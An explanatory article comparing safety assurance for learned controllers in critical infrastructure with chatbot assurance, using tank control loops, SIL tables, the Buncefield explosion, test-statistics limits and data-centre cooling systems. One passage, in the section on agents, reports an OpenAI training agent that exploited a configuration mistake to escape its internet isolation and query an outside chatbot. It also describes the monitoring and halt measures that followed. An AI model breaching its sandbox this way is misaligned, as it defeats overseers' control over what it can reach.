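# AI in Control Systems for Critical Infrastructure, and How Its Safety Assurance Differs from That of Chatbots

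## Control loops and how infrastructure is kept safe

A control system measures a physical process and adjusts it to keep it near a target. Such systems regulate the temperature in a data hall, the voltage on a power line and the pressure in a gas plant, and many use rules that fit on one line. Over roughly the past decade, some operators have started to give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), usually a model fitted to data from the plant or from a simulation of it. The model's output can move equipment, whereas a chatbot's output normally goes to a person who reads it first. The two therefore need different assurance, meaning confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

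Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or drives physical equipment, as opposed to office computing. In its September 2023 guide, NIST, the US standards agency, counts building automation and transport systems as OT, along with industrial plants. Much of this equipment serves critical infrastructure, the services whose loss would quickly harm a country. The US government recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, water, chemicals, dams, nuclear sites, transport, communications and information technology. Data centres are not a separate sector, but communications and information technology both run on them, and governments and operators often treat them as critical infrastructure too.

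A failure in one sector can spread to others. NIST gives the example of a microwave link that carries control signals for a transmission grid. If the link fails, a large generating unit may go offline and a substation may lose power. The resulting imbalance can grow into a blackout that affects refineries, water treatment and pipelines.

### One loop: a tank and a valve

Suppose a pump feeds a water tank from above, a valve drains it from below, and the level should stay at 1.5 metres. A sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with the target, called the setpoint, and calculates how far the valve should open. It sends that command to an actuator, here the motor that turns the valve. The level changes, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats.

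This repeating cycle is a control loop. Each action changes the next measurement, and this feedback lets the controller correct an error without information about its cause. An open-loop system has no feedback. If the valve were fixed at one opening, the tank could drain or overflow when the pump's flow changed.

The usual rule for the calculation is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Write *e* for the error, the measured level minus the setpoint. Then:

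outflow = normal outflow + Kp × *e* + Ki × (*e* added up over time) + Kd × (rate of change of *e*)

An engineer chooses the three constants. If the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres and the pump suddenly delivers an extra 10 litres a second, the level starts to rise by 5 millimetres a second. If the controller has only the proportional term, set to release an extra 20 litres a second for every metre of error, the level settles half a metre too high, because the valve releases the full extra 10 litres a second only at that error. The integral term removes this leftover error because it keeps growing for as long as the level stays above the setpoint. The derivative term responds to the speed of the rise, so it acts early, but it also amplifies sensor noise.

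Delay makes all of this harder. If the reading arrives 30 seconds late, the level has already risen 15 centimetres before the valve moves, and the controller keeps correcting for an out-of-date level. Under the proportional rule above, the level swings up and down by increasing amounts once the delay passes about 157 seconds (π/2 times the tank's area divided by Kp). Working equipment can have delays of that size. Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a remotely operated machine that buries power cables in the seabed. Its front tools loosen the soil about 15 metres ahead of the arm that pushes the cable down. At 250 metres an hour, a change at the front takes 3.6 minutes to affect the arm.

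### From one loop to a whole plant

A loop like the tank's usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that stores instructions for PID control, timing, counting and similar jobs. A large site, such as a refinery or a power station, has many such controllers. A distributed control system (DCS) connects them through a supervisory computer, which sends them setpoints and collects their data. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does similar work for equipment spread over long distances, such as pipelines, grids and railways. A SCADA control centre polls its remote sites at fixed intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's example, and can send them new setpoints. Operators monitor the process and change settings through screens called human-machine interfaces.

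Loops can also nest. An upper loop that tracks downstream demand might lower the tank's setpoint from 1.5 to 1.3 metres, and the PID loop below it would then bring the water to the new level. According to NIST, the cycle times of supervisory and lower-level loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

The Purdue model, a reference scheme from the 1990s, sorts all this equipment into levels, from the sensors at the bottom to the business network at the top. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, used it in joint guidance with seven partner agencies in December 2025. The guidance is mostly recommendations to infrastructure operators, but it also lists established and potential uses of AI at each level.

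| Purdue level | What belongs there | Uses of AI that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models or spotting significant deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators |
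| 3: site-wide supervisory | Production management systems and historians (databases of past measurements) | Predicting maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise networks | Business computing | Language models and agents for office workflows, analysis of plant and office data, threat detection |

The agencies mostly expect predictive models at levels 0 to 3, where they estimate a quantity or a category from sensor data. They place large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Most of the uses in the table are detection, prediction or recommendation, and few besides the load balancing and safe-state functions at level 1 have a model run part of the process.

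### Advice, setpoints and direct control

The harm a wrong output can do depends heavily on what stands between the model and the machine. An advisory system makes recommendations, and a person decides whether to act on them. Scaramuzza and Tamburri built one for the cable-burying machine. Its model fits in 32 kilobytes and forecasts harmful loads on the cable-guiding arm up to three minutes ahead. It scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They estimated that the system would reduce non-productive time by 11%, based on replaying its recommendations against records from offshore wind projects and assuming that operators would have followed them.

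In supervisory control, the learned system chooses setpoints and conventional controllers carry them out. For the tank, the learned system might choose a level of 1.3 metres, and the PID loop would adjust the valve to reach it. Engineers can limit the setpoint to a fixed band, such as 1.2 to 1.8 metres, so that the PID loop never receives a value outside it, whatever the model produces. In direct control, the learned system sets the valve position itself, and a bad command reaches the valve within one cycle unless a separate mechanism blocks it.

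CISA and ASD's ACSC use a coarser division, between passive AI that makes recommendations and active AI that directly influences control. They warn that with active AI, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. This warning covers both supervisory and direct control, though the available safeguards differ considerably. The danger also depends on what the AI controls and how operators use it. A bad setpoint in a chemical reactor can do more damage than a bad direct command to a small fan, and an advisory system becomes close to a supervisory one if the operator accepts every recommendation.

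Many systems in the supervisory and direct roles are learned controllers, which get their rule for choosing actions from data or trial and error rather than from an engineer. A common way to produce one is reinforcement learning, which *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes as repeatedly trying out actions and observing the changes and rewards that follow. Training adjusts the controller's rule, called a policy, to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting slightly less. For the tank, the reward might fall with the square of the level error and fall further for every needless valve movement. The learner can practise on the real equipment, which is slow and exposes the equipment to its mistakes, or in a simulator, which never matches the plant exactly. It can also learn from a fixed set of old records,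 but the finished policy may then meet situations that the records barely cover. Methods without a model of the process need very little prior knowledge, but according to the paper they need extremely large amounts of data and offer no safety guarantees.

### Functional safety and layers of protection

Industrial engineers had to deal with unreliable controllers long before any of them used machine learning. IEC (2004), the international standards body for electrical equipment, defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. A heat sensor that cuts the power to a motor before the windings overheat is an example. Heat-resistant insulation on the windings guards against the same hazard, but it isn't functional safety because it doesn't respond to an input.

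For each hazard, the work starts with a hazard analysis and a risk assessment, which IEC's guide illustrates with a machine that has a rotating blade under a hinged cover. The hazard analysis establishes that when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more, the motor must lose power and a brake must stop the blade within one second. The risk assessment establishes how dependable that response must be, given how bad the injury could be and how often people lift the cover. A switch on the cover is part of an interlock, a fixed mechanism that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a set condition is met.

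Chemical works and refineries use several such protections. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the process-industry version of the general standard IEC 61508, which includes a diagram of protections as layers around the process. IEC has since revised IEC 61511. If the tank held petrol, the PID loop would belong to the innermost layer, control and monitoring. The next layer, prevention, has an alarm that prompts an operator to act and a safety-instrumented system, which is a separate set of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Layers further out limit the damage, and beyond them are the emergency plans of the plant and the surrounding community.

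The layers help only to the extent that they fail independently. Several failed together one night in December 2005 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, according to *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators for major industrial hazards. Petrol was flowing into a tank that could hold six million litres when the level gauge stuck at 3:05 in the morning. The control-room display kept showing the same level while the tank filled. Three alarms relied on the same gauge, so none of them sounded.

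A separate high-level switch should have closed the pipeline valves. It needed a padlock to hold a lever in the working position, but the contractors had left the padlock off, apparently because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. Petrol began to spill at 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, shortly after 6:00. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died, and the fire burned for five days. The gauge had been sticking on and off since August, and neither the managers nor the contractors had dealt with it effectively.

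The gauge display and its three alarms were in practice one safeguard, not four. A rough calculation shows how much protection is lost when safeguards are not independent. Under IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. If it is backed up by an independent shutdown system that fails on one demand in 150, an overflow should happen about once in 1,700 years. If both depend on the same broken sensor, the figure drops back towards eleven years. The board that investigated Buncefield wanted industry to use commonly agreed methods for assessing how dependable such protection must be. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, from the British workplace-safety regulator HSE, examines estimates of this type for fuel tanks.

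Engineers already design infrastructure control systems on the assumption that the controller in the innermost layer will sometimes fail. This is the best reason to think that a learned controller can be used safely there at all. The reasoning no longer holds if the learned controller fails more often than the engineers assumed, or if it drives the plant into conditions that the hazard analysis never considered.

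### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. Each SIL applies to a whole function. IEC's guide gives the example of a blade stop at SIL 2, which includes the switch, circuit, motor and brake. In another example, from IEC (2022), a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 with a risk reduction of 150. A function like this acts only on demand, and its SIL limits how often it may fail when needed. For functions that work continuously, the SIL limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

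| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, continuous operation | Equivalent average time between failures | Risk reduction, on-demand operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | One in a million to one in 100,000 | About 11 to 110 years | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | One in 10 million to one in a million | About 110 to 1,100 years | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | One in 100 million to one in 10 million | About 1,100 to 11,000 years | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
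| SIL 4 | One in a billion to one in 100 million | About 11,000 to 110,000 years | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

IEC 61511 directs process companies to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function wherever they reasonably can, because that performance is so hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant. An ordinary control system can be credited with no better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which is the bottom edge of SIL 1.

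These rates suit random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, for which engineers can collect statistics. They suit systematic failures less well. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, software or maintenance, and it recurs whenever the same conditions do. A note in IEC 61511 says that, in the current state of knowledge, engineers can assess many systematic causes only qualitatively. IEC's 2022 overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was the specification in 44% of them, design and implementation in 15%, and installation in 6%, so about 65% of the primary causes were present before the equipment entered service. Changes made after commissioning accounted for another 20%. The sample is small and does not cover learned controllers, but part of a learned controller's specification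 is in its training data and reward, where an engineer cannot find a mistake just by reading the requirements.

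## Why evidence about a chatbot does not carry over to a controller

Developers test chatbots on a very large scale, but most of their evidence measures how often replies are wrong or harmful, averaged over many questions or conversations. An operator considering a learned controller for a cooling plant instead needs to know how often it will do something dangerous per hour of operation, in the worst conditions the plant can reach, when nobody checks its output before it takes effect.

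### How developers check a chatbot

Chatbot testing usually starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers can score. Testers also try to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. Developers train the model to refuse some requests and add filters that block dangerous requests and replies. They publish many of the test results in a document called a system card.

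OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases its strongest models in stages, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to a Japanese news account of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff then use the model for real work, with access to the internet and the company's source code, while OpenAI monitors it. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, also from November, announced that four outside groups would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring on site.

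Much of the work of making a chatbot safe comes after release. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, promises to update its usage rules and filters regularly in response to how people use the models. Users can report a bad answer with a thumbs-down button.

Fixing faults after release is a reasonable way to run a conversational product. A bad answer usually reaches one person at a time, and the company can change the model or a filter for everyone at once. With so many conversations, it should also hear about common faults quickly. But those faults have already affected someone by the time the company hears about them, and a plant operator can't wait for an explosion to reveal a fault.

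OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on the standard ISO 42001, and Anthropic is certified to it. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI. It does not set a maximum rate of dangerous failures for a product in the way that the SILs set one for a safety function.

### What the terms of use allow

The companies' terms of use deal with control more directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, which include critical infrastructure and the safety components of products. A copy saved a year earlier has "decisions" instead of "actions". The new wording covers any step that materially affects a person's safety or access to essential services, though OpenAI can grant exceptions to individual partners. The terms do not specify what counts as review. If a person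 had to approve every action, a controller that acts every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets customers connect its models to hazardous machinery or industrial processes without a person approving each action, under three conditions. A qualified person must be able to watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic. And the equipment itself, or a controller independent of the model's output, must enforce any safety limit, such as a maximum temperature or pressure. The policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas' page *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* had applied its high-risk requirements only to outputs that reach consumers.

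The condition on limits resembles the process industry's old practice of keeping the shutdown system separate from the controller. It implies that customers should not rely on a model's training to keep a machine within safe bounds. These terms bind only the companies' customers, so they do not cover a small network that an engineering firm trains for one cooling plant.

### What a hallucination rate measures

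*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) points out that most benchmarks reward guessing. If a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates this with two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. On accuracy, o4-mini would rank higher, with 24% of questions right to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%.

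AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, penalises wrong answers and leaves blanks unpunished. The firm also calculates a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The rate is therefore the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates, both 4%, in the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

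A model with a high hallucination rate is not necessarily wrong most of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate is roughly 57%, because the rate counts those wrong answers as a share of only the 21% of questions it failed to answer correctly.

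All these figures also depend on which questions the testers chose. When Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models had not changed. To convert a rate per question into wrong actions per hour, an operator would need to know how often situations of similar difficulty will arise at the plant. The test also doesn't penalize a model for leaving a question blank, but a controller has no equivalent option. If it sends no new command, the valve stays where it is, and that position can be wrong.

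### What changes when the output moves equipment

A chatbot's reply normally has no effect until someone acts on it. The reader may first notice a mistake, ask again or check another source. Readers miss many mistakes, which is one reason both companies require a professional's involvement in some kinds of personal advice. In supervisory or direct control, the command goes to the equipment, and only a limit or an interlock that engineers installed beforehand can stop it.

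The command also has to arrive on time. Claude Fable 5.2's net score on AA-Omniscience rises from 64 at high effort to 67 at maximum effort, and many users would wait longer for the better answer. In a control loop, a better command that arrives late can be worse than a rough one that arrives promptly. If the delay is long enough, the level in the water tank swings by growing amounts, even if every command was correct for the level when it was measured.

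A company can often correct a chatbot's false statement before anyone relies on it, although some harm from conversation is permanent, as when a person in crisis follows dangerous advice. The operators at Buncefield could not have undone the spill by repairing the gauge. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, want designers to plan for recovery as well as for correct operation. After an error, a system may return to normal without losing service, shut down into a safe state, or cause a loss that people then have to repair. Designers of critical systems decide in advance how much to rely on each of these, and they need to do the same for a learned controller.

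A controller's output also changes its later inputs, so the size of its error on each decision is a poor guide to what will happen. Suppose a learned controller sets the tank's valve to release 0.1 litres a second too little. That error is 1% of the 10 litres a second of extra inflow in the earlier example, and a test that compared the controller's commands with an expert's might rate it as excellent. If the controller does not respond to the rising level, the water rises 18 centimetres every hour until the tank overflows. If it responds like the proportional controller, the level settles 5 millimetres too high. The two controllers could get the same score on old records, and only a test in a closed loop, where each action affects the next measurement, would distinguish them. Long conversations also have some feedback, because a chatbot's earlier replies become part of its input, but most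 benchmark questions are independent of one another.

Averages are also less useful for a plant. One controller might use 2% more energy than necessary all year but always keep a reactor within its temperature limits. Another might save energy on 364 days and overheat the reactor on the remaining one. The second could easily have the better average. Engineers of critical systems therefore define what Bloomfield and Rushby call design basis events, the worst events the engineers consider credible, such as the largest tsunami that could reach a nuclear plant. The system has to withstand each of them, however rare. With chatbots, even a minor harm can become intolerable when it affects a huge number of users. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how society should weigh widespread distress from chatbots against pollution and injury from an AI-controlled chemical plant, and treat this as a value judgement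 that engineers can't settle alone.

To decide which events are credible, engineers need an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a system has been designed and shown to work. For a plant, they can define this envelope in physical units. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear reactor protection systems, which check a few pressures, temperatures and flows without needing a detailed picture of the core. Nobody can define a comparable envelope for a chatbot, because its users may ask about anything in any language. A chatbot can refuse a request that its developer did not plan for, but something else has to take over when a controller leaves its envelope.

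A chatbot's developer can also quickly change the model, its filters or its instructions, and this is one of the main safeguards for a chatbot. In a plant, each change puts earlier evidence in doubt. In the British study of control-system incidents, changes after commissioning were a common cause. Bloomfield and Rushby regard configuration management, the record of which version is running and which evidence belongs to it, as a minimum condition for trusting any system. They also consider distributing updates a hazard in itself, citing the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of computers in 2024. A controller that depends on a vendor's online model could change without any action by plant staff.

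### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a controller has run for T hours without a dangerous failure. If such failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = ln 20, which is about 3, so the bound is:

λ ≤ 3/T

A year of running without a failure is 8,760 hours, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about one failure every 2,920 hours, or one every four months. If one failure occurs in a trial of T hours, the bound rises to about 4.7/T failures per hour. As the failure rate to be demonstrated gets lower, the required trial soon becomes too long to run.

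| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one plant | Time with 100 identical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours (the edge of SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 months |
| One in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 3.4 years |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

Bloomfield and Rushby give the last of these rates as an example of what extreme risks require. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could demonstrate such a rate. They also rejected the popular alternative of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, and demonstrating that would also take an impractical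 amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after T hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is T/(T + t). If ten years without a failure were all anyone knew about a controller, it would therefore have an even chance of running another ten years without one. Engineers normally know more, for example from the physics of the plant or the design of its backup, and most of their confidence in a low failure rate has to come from such knowledge.

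Even the weak bound of 3/T holds only under several assumptions. The trial must include the conditions the controller will later meet, in roughly the same proportions. Someone has to notice every dangerous failure, including those that an interlock caught before they did damage. The controller must stay the same, because an update starts a new record. The failure rate must also stay constant, but it can change because of drift, a change over time in equipment, sensors or conditions that makes a trained model less accurate. Data from a clean heat exchanger in spring may be a poor guide to a fouled one in August. Combining the hours of 100 plants also requires the plants to be alike, but they often differ in their piping, sensors and maintenance.

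The number of decisions matters as well as the number of hours. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year. If 0.1% of them are bad, that is about 105 bad decisions a year, or two a week, although a chatbot with the same error rate would be outstanding. The rule of three also applies to decisions. A perfect result on 3,000 independent test cases shows only that fewer than about 0.1% of decisions are bad. To show with the same confidence that the controller makes fewer than one bad decision a year, a tester would need about 315,000 independent cases without an error.

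Many bad actions are harmless. A cooling setpoint that is half a degree too high for five minutes wastes a little energy at most, and the next command can correct it. If 105 bad actions occur separately, they may do nothing worse than raise the electricity bill, but 105 in a row would run the plant on wrong commands for nearly nine hours. A fixed neural network gives the same output for the same input, so an unusual condition that causes one error will probably cause another in the next cycle.

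An independent shutdown system helps, but it can't make up for a controller that makes serious mistakes this often. If all 105 bad actions required a shutdown, and the shutdown system failed on one demand in 150, as in the IEC's pressure-vessel example, one dangerous action would get through about every 17 months.

### What critical-systems engineering asks of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety engineering in eight steps, using aircraft as the main example. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards and turn them into safety requirements. They then check that the requirements cover all the hazards, specify how the system will work, and build and verify it. Finally, they set out an assurance case. This is a generalisation of the older safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

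According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the engineers specified. They trace such accidents to flaws in the requirements, as with the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers had not dealt with how one faulty sensor would affect the flight-control software. An accurate learned controller can fail in the same way if its training reward omits a hazard.

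Machine learning makes the later steps harder. Engineers cannot write a detailed specification of how a neural network reaches its outputs, so they have little to verify it against and must test it from the outside, with random inputs, red-teaming and robustness checks. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give "very low confidence". They offer no measurement for this expert judgement, but the arithmetic supports it for rare failures. Ordinary testing works much better for common failures. About 300 random cases without an error are enough to show that fewer than 1% fail, provided the cases resemble those in actual use.

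Their main remedy is to add a guard, a simple component that engineers can verify thoroughly, so that the strongest evidence is about the guard rather than the network. The guard checks each output or watches the plant's state, and steps in when necessary. This works where an output is much easier to check than to produce. For the tank, checking that the level is below 1.8 metres is much easier than finding the best valve position. A second, independently developed controller can also help, but nobody can say precisely how much, because the two may share a weakness. Where the system allows it, a mathematical proof can cover more cases than any test.

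Bloomfield and Rushby also criticised AI developers for relying on changes to a model to make it safe, which they compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. They found no mention of guards or layered defences in the corporate frameworks they examined. By late 2026 that criticism was partly out of date. OpenAI now combines training, isolation, filters and monitoring so that one failure need not lead to harm, and Anthropic requires independent limits on machinery.

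Safety cases, which other industries have used for decades, have reached AI developers too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a growing body of research that applies them to the most capable AI models, often with a focus on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes structured safety documents as a condition for continuing any large reinforcement learning run on its frontier models. OpenAI would like these to become full safety cases, but it calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it would be to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Even a convincing case for training a model in isolation would leave most of the work undone for a plant, because the plant's case must also cover its pumps, sensors and people. Similarly, the US aviation authority certifies aircraft, engines and propellers,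 and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft.

### Where a controller is easier to assure

A controller is not always harder to assure than a chatbot. Bloomfield and Rushby find nearly the whole process difficult for a general-purpose language model. Its developer does not know where customers will use it, so the environment, hazards and safety requirements remain open. A controller for one plant has a known site, equipment and purpose, so engineers can define all three in much the usual way. Specifying and verifying the network is still difficult, but the rest of the work is familiar.

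A controller can be easier to check than a chatbot in large part because it has fewer possible inputs. If a tank's controller reads the level to the nearest millimetre over a range of three metres, and the inflow in 100 steps, there are 300,000 input combinations, and a computer could quickly check the controller's output for every one. A chatbot vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word sequences. The controller's advantage shrinks quickly as sensors are added, since ten sensors with 100 values each give 10^20 combinations, and it shrinks further if the controller remembers past readings. But the inputs still have physical ranges, and laws such as conservation of mass and energy rule out many combinations or make sensor faults easier to detect.

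Fixed limits on the output, like the band for the tank's setpoint, can help even more. If engineers can show that the plant is safe at every setpoint in the band, they may not need to know how the network computes the setpoint. But they also have to consider how the setpoint moves, because a controller that jumps from one end of the band to the other every few minutes could wear out a valve or disturb equipment downstream. A limit on the rate of change prevents much of this. No comparable band exists for text, because changing a single word can turn safe advice into dangerous advice.

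A small controller with tight limits can have a stronger safety argument than any chatbot, even one that has passed far more tests. The argument depends on those limits, so it weakens as operators widen them to save more energy or to let the controller handle more of the plant.

### Chatbots that act

Chatbot companies now also sell agents, which are language models that act through software, for example by running code or sending messages. Many of these actions happen without anyone reading them first, and each one can change what the agent sees next. OpenAI changed "decisions" to "actions" in its terms, and Anthropic has new rules for machinery, both of which fit this shift. Some industrial firms have started trying language models in plants, mostly for advice and office work.

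An incident during training at OpenAI gives some idea of how long it can take to stop an AI system. On 20 September 2026, according to 日本時事新聞, an agent that should have been cut off from the internet exploited a configuration mistake to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company has since built a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and it is working to remove the remaining delay.

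Thirty-five seconds is fast for software research, but in that time the water in the example tank would rise by 17.5 centimetres, and IEC's machine with the rotating blade must stop within one second. At Buncefield, petrol flowed into the tank for about two and a half hours between the failure of the gauge and the start of the spill.

A general-purpose agent controlling equipment would have most of a controller's difficulties and few of its advantages. It would act without a person reading its output first, and its actions would affect its later inputs. But it would still accept almost any text as input, and its vendor might replace the underlying model every few months. The plant's engineers would have to supply the operating envelope, the output limits and the backup, and keep the model at a fixed version for as long as they relied on their evidence about it.

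## Data-centre and building cooling: learned setpoints within fixed limits

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre must remove continuously. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put cooling at 30–40% of a large centre's energy use, so even a modest saving is worth a lot of money. Cooling is also a relatively low-risk place to try a learned controller, because temperatures usually change over minutes, most mistakes waste energy before they endanger equipment, and the plant already has a rule-based controller that can take over.

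### Google's move from advice to automatic control

In about 2014, Google began using machine learning to run its data centres more efficiently. By 2016 it had a system, built with its AI laboratory DeepMind, that recommended settings to plant operators. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, explain that engineers trained a group of neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors. The networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. Two further groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within the plant's operating limits.

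Google tested the system on a live data centre and reported that it cut cooling energy by 40%. The building's overhead, the energy that does not reach the computing equipment, fell by only 15%, because cooling was just one part of it. The published evidence is a graph of PUE (total energy divided by computing energy) on one typical test day. PUE fell sharply when staff switched the recommendations on and rose again when they switched them off. This is good evidence that the recommendations caused the change, since the equipment and weather were probably similar throughout, but one day's results are little help in estimating the saving over a year.

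The operators picked up some useful habits from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google then let the system act on its own in several data centres. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud collected readings from the plant, predicted the effects of possible actions and sent back the best one. Google called this direct control, but a local control system still checked each command before carrying it out, so the arrangement was closer to supervisory control.

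Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The cloud program discards actions whose effects it cannot predict with confidence, and checks the chosen action against limits set by the operators. The local system then checks the command against its own limits. The cloud and the plant stay in constant contact, and software monitors for breaches. After a breach, control passes gradually to a neutral state. Operators can also step in at any time, and the old rules remain available as a backup. The local check is probably the most valuable safeguard, because it still works when the cloud software has a bug or the learned model is badly wrong. However, it does not protect against a hazard that neither set of limits covers.

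Google also confined the system to a narrower range of settings at first and accepted a smaller saving. At launch the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than they had before, and after nine months about 30% less. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. That may be right, but they compared the system with the plants' past performance rather than with the old rules over the same period, so changes in weather, load or equipment could explain part of the difference.

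Neither announcement calls the system reinforcement learning, and its classification is disputed. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control, in which a program predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best. But the survey also mentions "earlier reinforcement learning for Google data-center cooling". Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, and many of them worked at Google or DeepMind.

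The algorithm of Luo and colleagues also predicts the results of possible settings and picks among them. They regard it as reinforcement learning because each day's model learns from the results of earlier choices, including deliberate experiments. Google's system probably qualifies by that standard too, but safety depends much more on where the limits are and what enforces them than on the label.

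### One five-minute cycle

Luo and colleagues worked with the cooling company Trane on chiller plants, which supply cold water to the air-conditioning of large buildings. Chillers move heat from this water into a second water loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors, mostly by evaporation. A rule-based controller normally decides which machines run and at what settings. The learned controller, called BCOOLER, chose most of these settings instead, and conventional loops carried them out. It repeated these steps every five minutes:

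1. BCOOLER reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines are running. The engineers selected these from 176 available ones.
2. It generates up to 100,000 candidate actions, most of them close to the current settings. An action has 12 parts, including a water temperature for each of three chillers, the number of cooling towers in use and the flow through the pumps. Every candidate already satisfies 59 limits on actions.
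3. Ten neural networks, identical except for their random starting weights and the order of their training data, make predictions for each candidate. They predict energy use over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value that each of 24 limited measurements will reach.
4. A filter removes every candidate that might break one of the limits on those 24 measurements.
5. BCOOLER usually picks the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day, it instead tries a promising candidate whose energy use is uncertain, to collect more informative data.
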